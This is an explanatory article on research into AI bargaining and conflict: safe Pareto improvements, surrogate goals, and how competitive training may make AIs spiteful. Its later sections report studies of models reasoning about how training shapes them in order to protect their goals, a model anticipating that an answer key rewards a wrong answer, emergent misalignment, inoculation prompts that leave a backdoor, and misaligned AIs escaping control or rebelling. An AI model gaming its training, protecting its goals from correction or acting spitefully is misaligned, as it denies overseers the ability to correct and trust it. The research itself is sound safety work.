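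| Only A dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so A and B have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. If they choose as they would have in the original game, neither can end up worse off. They don't have to agree on who would have backed down, and disagreement about that often makes an ordinary deal impossible. But they must be able to make binding joint commitments and payments. In experiments on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made SPIs substantially more common. Their earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), studies SPIs based on commitments that the parties can verify afterward.

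DiGiovanni's agenda gives an example with higher stakes. Two AIs, A and B, are negotiating over which values to build into a successor. A demands a 50 percent share. B demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 percent, so B sets off the device.

Now suppose each AI submits a program that makes the same demand as before but adds a clause that applies if the other program has one too. If the demands clash, both programs propose that each side attempt a takeover without doomsday devices, and because the proposals match, the AIs do that instead. They still fight, but much less destructively. They could even avoid a real war by agreeing to honour the result of a simulated one.

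### Would each side agree to it?

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) leaves everyone better off if all adopt it, but an AGI might still refuse. It might fear that its willingness to take part will encourage others to bargain harder, whether or not they take part themselves. Or the two sides might each insist on a different SPI, which would recreate the original dispute.

In their 2024 paper on programs that can read each other, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that under certain conditions each agent will prefer to take part and none of these problems arises. Their SPI also guarantees that no agent does worse than if it had accepted the other's demand in full. If A and B both demand 60 of 100 units, each gets at least 40, instead of the 30 it would get from war.

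The proof has three important assumptions, according to DiGiovanni's agenda:

- The agents choose their programs independently, so neither can influence the other by moving first. Unpublished work at CLR suggests that the core argument may not need this.
- An agent doesn't expect opponents who refuse the SPI to bargain harder against those who accept it. The reasoning is that harder bargaining would disqualify them from the fallback, but they might respond to the mere fact that an agent uses SPIs.
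- Each agent can verify how the other's program would have behaved in other circumstances. Real AI systems may not be able to prove this.

DiGiovanni also says that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking, because it offers the fallback unconditionally and so invites exploitation.

Even if these assumptions hold, a safety net may encourage agents to demand more. In the earlier game with demands of 60 or 40, the equilibrium that treats A and B alike gives each of them 45 on average. If the net raises the value of a clash from 30 to 40, demanding 60 is better unless the other side is certain to demand 60 too, in which case both demands give the same result. If both respond by always demanding 60, they always clash and get 40 each, which is 5 less than before. People who mainly fear catastrophe might accept this because disputes no longer end in war, but it is not the improvement for everyone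 that the name implies.

DiGiovanni discusses two rules that might prevent this. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demand it would have made if the other side had not taken part. In the game above, an AGI that always demands 60 satisfies this rule. Foreknowledge independence also requires the agent to make the demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part. The same AGI breaks this rule if it chose 60 because of the safety net. The 2024 proof guarantees only participation independence, and DiGiovanni leaves open whether the stricter rule is necessary.

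### Losing the option

If SPIs are so useful, sufficiently advanced AIs might find them without help. DiGiovanni agrees that they will probably use SPIs by default, but thinks this is not overwhelmingly likely, because early AIs or their developers could lock out the option by mistake.

For example, developers worried about misalignment might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never get approval to adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals in that case. The exception would need careful drafting, since a misaligned AI might welcome any permission to change its goals.

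An AI might also adopt a surrogate goal too late. The goal arguably works only if the AI adopts it before making other bargaining commitments. If the AI chooses its demands first, it has less reason to keep them modest, because threats against its successor's surrogate goal wouldn't harm anything it currently values.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun to test whether current models would make this kind of mistake. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) announced a brief report on the first tests, which examine models' willingness to make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. DiGiovanni's agenda describes the wider programme. Testers look for models that recommend such commitments, including when a user asks for them, or that fail to suggest an SPI where one is clearly advisable. They also check whether models misunderstand the concept, reason badly about the other side's incentives, or rush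 into a high-stakes decision despite having unused time and tools. The plan is to start with simple conversations, then move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to subagents, and then to more realistic simulations.

The tests target only unambiguous errors, because a model may have good reasons to reject a particular SPI. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) roughly describes what should count as an unambiguous error. DiGiovanni thinks such errors may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and that it is unclear how much we can learn about future models from the behaviour of current ones.

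## Can training make AGIs less inclined to fight even if alignment fails?

If an AGI isn't trying to do what anyone wants, developers can't expect it to follow an overseer's manual or ask permission before a war. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni still see some hope of making it less inclined to fight. They doubt that developers could teach it anything as subtle as caution about commitments, but they think a coarse change to its preferences might last. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a conceptual report from 2023, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton argue that preferences are likely to outlast other features of an agent's behaviour because agents generally work to preserve them.

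Wars fought by an AGI that has escaped human control still matter because they could lead to outcomes worse than extinction. An AGI might create suffering on a vast scale to carry out a threat or because it wants revenge. If the other side is an aligned AGI, the fighting would also destroy resources that people could have used.

### How spite narrows the bargain

Clifton describes a range of conflict-seeking preferences, which shrink the set of settlements an agent prefers to fighting. The main example is spite, a desire to frustrate what others want. In the running example, a war over the 100 units is worth 30 to each side. Suppose A now values its own payoff minus α times B's. War is then worth 30 − 30α to A, and a split that gives A a share *s* is worth *s* − α(100 − *s*). A therefore prefers the split only if *s* is above (30 + 70α)/(1 + α). If B is equally spiteful, the room for a deal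 shrinks like this:

| α for both sides | Lowest share A accepts | Splits that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | A gets between 30 and 70 |
| 0.25 | 38 | A gets between 38 and 62 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | A gets between 43.3 and 56.7 |
| 1 | 50 | None |
| 2 | 56.7 | None |

If both sides have an α above 1, each gains more from the other's losses in the war than it suffers from its own. If both have an α of 2, the only outcomes they would both prefer to this war are more destructive. When the two sides have different values of α, a deal is possible as long as the product of those values is less than 1. For example, an A with an α of 2 could settle with a B whose α is 0.4, but not with one whose α is 0.6.

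Milder spite is more likely, and it matters because it allows smaller mistakes to cause a fight. Suppose B wrongly believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning. Without spite, B insists on at least 50 and A on at least 30, so they can still agree. If both have an α of 0.5, B insists on at least 63.3 and A on at least 43.3, and they fight.

An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept any settlement other than the one it prefers. Two such agents behave as if they had committed to incompatible demands, even though neither chose to commit.

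An appetite for risk also makes war more attractive. War leaves A with either 80 or −20, and an A that likes gambling might value that as highly as a certain 45. But if A and B can bind themselves to a coin toss for all 100 units, each takes the same gamble and ends up with 20 more than in war, whether it wins or loses. The coin toss doesn't solve the problem when both sides are spiteful. At an α of 2, each side values the toss at −50 and war at −30, so both still prefer war.

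Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs to dislike risk, so that even misaligned ones would take a deal from people instead of rebelling. Roughly, this works if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid for cooperating than to succeed in a rebellion. It would fail with an AI powerful enough to be nearly certain of winning.

### Predicting spite without predicting the goal

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argue that developers may be able to tell from the structure of an AI's training whether it will want to harm its rivals, even if nobody can predict what else it will want. Developers might therefore be able to keep a misaligned AI from being spiteful even if they can't control its other goals.

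Suppose two AIs in a shared environment each earn 10 points. One finds a trick that lowers its own score by 2 and its rival's by 5, so the scores become 8 and 5. A developer who always keeps the higher scorer will keep the AI that used the trick, while one who keeps every AI with at least 9 points will discard it. Always keeping the higher scorer selects for AIs that act as if they were maximising *r*<sub>1</sub> − α*r*<sub>2</sub>, where *r*<sub>1</sub> is the AI's own reward, *r*<sub>2</sub> is its rival's, and α is positive. Such an AI may come to care about some *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> that went along with the rewards in training, rather than the rewards themselves, and so end up maximising *f*<sub>1</sub> − α*f*<sub>2</sub>. Developers can expect the AI to put negative weight on *f*<sub>2</sub> even if they have no idea what *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> are.

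The posts illustrate this with the SmartVault, an imaginary AI that guards a diamond, taken from a report on how to get AIs to reveal what they know. Imagine that overseers train two SmartVaults together and repeatedly keep whichever wins more approval. SmartVault 1 might come to want SmartVault 2's diamond to be stolen, its cameras to show an empty case, or its owners to be unhappy, because each of these would have helped SmartVault 1 win. If the overseers stop rewarding the two competitively, they remove this pressure, even if they never learn how to make either SmartVault truthful.

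Human evolution offers a partial precedent. An observer could hardly have predicted which proxies for reproductive success people would care about, but could have predicted that competition would sometimes make them want to help or harm each other. Macé and colleagues note that a general wish to harm others is rare, while a wish to punish wrongdoers is found everywhere. If AIs develop similarly, developers should look for vengefulness more than indiscriminate malice.

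Recent experiments support the claim that training spreads traits that are correlated with reward. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained a simple simulated agent with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. They based the reward on the quality of the agent's actions and varied how closely another trait was correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, described these changes very well.

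In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait is proportional to the trait's covariance with reward. If sabotage occurs in 10 percent of episodes and earns 2 extra points, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.18. The covariance is zero if sabotage earns nothing extra or never occurs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. This work measures how often a trait appears, which is easier to establish than whether an AI values harm for its own sake.

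Zero-sum games don't favour spite over simply wanting to win, but they don't discourage it either. In these games, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so *r*<sub>2</sub> = −*r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>1</sub> − α*r*<sub>2</sub> is just (1 + α)*r*<sub>1</sub>. An AI that only wants to win would therefore choose the same moves as one that wants its rival to lose, and which of these motives an AI learns depends on how it generalises. Sabotage that leaves the saboteur worse off, as in the example with scores of 8 and 5, pushes the AI more clearly towards spite.

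Training could also produce spite without competitive rewards. Suppose B makes A a single offer and knows that A has an α of 0.5. To avoid a war, B must offer at least 43.3 units, instead of the 30 that would be enough if A were not spiteful. A therefore gains 13.3 units from being spiteful, even if training rewards only A's own total. Macé and colleagues call this spite as a commitment device, and suggest leaving games like Chicken out of training because they reward toughness in the same way.

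An AI could also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate at their own expense, or it could learn to punish any betrayal forever. If the threat of permanent punishment keeps everyone cooperating in training, the AI never carries it out, so training never corrects its excessive harshness. Macé and colleagues therefore also propose filtering human data, rewarding AIs for benefiting others, and searching for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour.

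### The goal has to form early and last

The argument assumes that an AI acquires its goal before it starts playing the training game, which means behaving well in training because it understands how it is scored, whatever its real goal. After that point, changing the rewards may change only what the AI does to score well. If sabotaging rivals were rewarded, for example, an AI without spite could do it without ever coming to value their losses. Late in training, competition might therefore do less lasting harm, so removing it might also do less lasting good.

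Current models already do some of the reasoning that the training game requires. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) reviewed transcripts of routine tests for Apollo Research. They found that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that its actions might feed into training and shape future models, even though the test environments didn't mention training. For instance, it reasoned that a misaligned action might be reinforced and become more likely later. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers shared, but Højmark and Newman warn that a misaligned model could protect its own goals in the same way.

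*Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) discusses a similar case involving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In a training exercise, the model knew that the published answer was wrong but suspected that the answer key would reward that answer, and worked out that training would penalise an honest one. OpenAI found that by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, one of its models reasoned so elaborately about how it was being scored that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training.

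These observations don't show when such reasoning begins. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that it grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. If so, developers might have time to shape a model's goals before or early in that stage, but not much afterwards. Højmark and Newman want researchers to look for this reasoning throughout training, which would help show how long developers have.

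A goal that forms early must also survive the rest of training. Macé and colleagues consider two possibilities. If the order of events in training matters a lot, an AI first picks up a loose collection of motives, which later become a coherent goal. Developers would then need to predict which motives a training environment produces and whether any spite in them remains in the final goal. If the order matters little, the outcome depends only on the final training objective and the kinds of solution that neural networks tend to learn. Less competitive training could still help in that case, provided that networks don't tend to learn to deceive their trainers and that the goal carries over to new situations as intended. Macé and colleagues say they don't know which possibility is closer to the truth.

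### From one rival to every rival

A SmartVault that only wants the other SmartVault to have low approval ratings poses little danger to the world. The worry is that spite will extend to any counterpart. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni think this is more likely if an AI trains in many different environments that encourage spite, because learning one rule, "work out what my counterpart wants and harm it", would then be simpler than memorising a separate target for each environment.

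Language models do sometimes generalise this broadly from narrow training. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions in as many as half of cases, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. This is known as emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when the training data instead had users ask for insecure code for a computer security class. The effect apparently depended on what the code implied about the model's intentions, not on the code alone.

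The training data need not be harmful. According to a summary in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9 percent of the time on average after fine-tuning on unpopular tastes in areas like music and architecture. This makes it more plausible that a few competitive games could have broad effects, but it also means that something else could make a model malicious even if developers removed every such game.

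CLR now does most of its experimental work on "personas", the characters that models adopt, because it considers malicious ones especially worrying for s-risks. As part of this work, Tan, Woodruff, Warncke and colleagues (2025) introduced inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. In a toy test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said that the model always speaks Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. The method also reduced emergent misalignment. It probably works because the instruction already accounts for the trait, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere.

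Developers could try the same thing with competitive games by telling the model during training that it wants to crush its opponent. But Dymkiewicz and colleagues report in a 2026 paper on the method that using the same prompt for every example leaves a backdoor, so similar prompts still bring out the unwanted trait. A tense negotiation between AGIs might resemble the training prompt closely enough to bring out spite. The researchers reduced the problem by training on some clearly safe examples under varied, neutral prompts.

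The experiments on emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting have little to do with bargaining and didn't test conflict between AIs. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) comes closer to the subject. It put language models into debates framed as zero-sum contests and found that the pressure produced harmful behaviour and made the models worse at the task. Judges who focused on the task reduced the problem. The experiment shows how models behave during a contest, but not whether contests in training leave them spiteful afterwards.

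The Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR) *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes unpublished research on whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games, in which the players' scores always add up to the same total, generalises to spitefulness. An earlier part of the project looked at how the way a model represents goals early in training affects its later behaviour. Neither CLR's summer 2026 update nor the 2026 entries in its research catalogue list a publication from this work. The update says that CLR staff have narrowed their persona research to malevolent personas and plan to publish a new agenda. CLR has therefore published no test of the central prediction of its argument about misaligned AIs, that competitive training makes AIs spiteful towards new opponents.

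### What developers would give up

Macé and colleagues said in 2023 that they would take spite more seriously if developers trained AIs in environments that favour it. Researchers now train language models on zero-sum games. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes training for social games played in conversation, in which the winner typically gets +1 and the loser −1. *SPIRAL* (2025) reports that playing zero-sum games against themselves improved the reasoning of models from several families well beyond the games. Training against a fixed opponent didn't work, because the model learned to exploit that opponent's habits. If the training works because the rival keeps improving, developers will be reluctant to train without one.

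Developers might be able to keep the other players in training and change what the AI learns from them. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) tests a training method called Advantage Alignment on games that mix cooperation and conflict, including one where players must negotiate in ordinary language. The trained models earned higher joint payoffs, and greedy opponents still couldn't exploit them. This suggests that an AI can become more cooperative without becoming easy to exploit, though the experiment didn't measure spite.

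Developers would also have to distinguish spite from justified punishment. People may want an AI to retaliate sometimes, since others are likely to take advantage of one that never does. An AI is probably spiteful if it accepts a loss to harm an opponent it will never meet again and nobody else will find out, but most real cases would be less clear. Macé and colleagues call for better concepts and better tests.

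Making an aligned AI less spiteful could backfire by getting it a worse deal. If B knows that A's α has fallen from 0.5 to zero, B can cut its offer from 43.3 units to 30. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be fairly small, because rivals may not know how spiteful an AI is or may already have fixed their demands. They add that the objection mostly doesn't apply if the AI is misaligned, since people then have little reason to care whether it gets a good deal.
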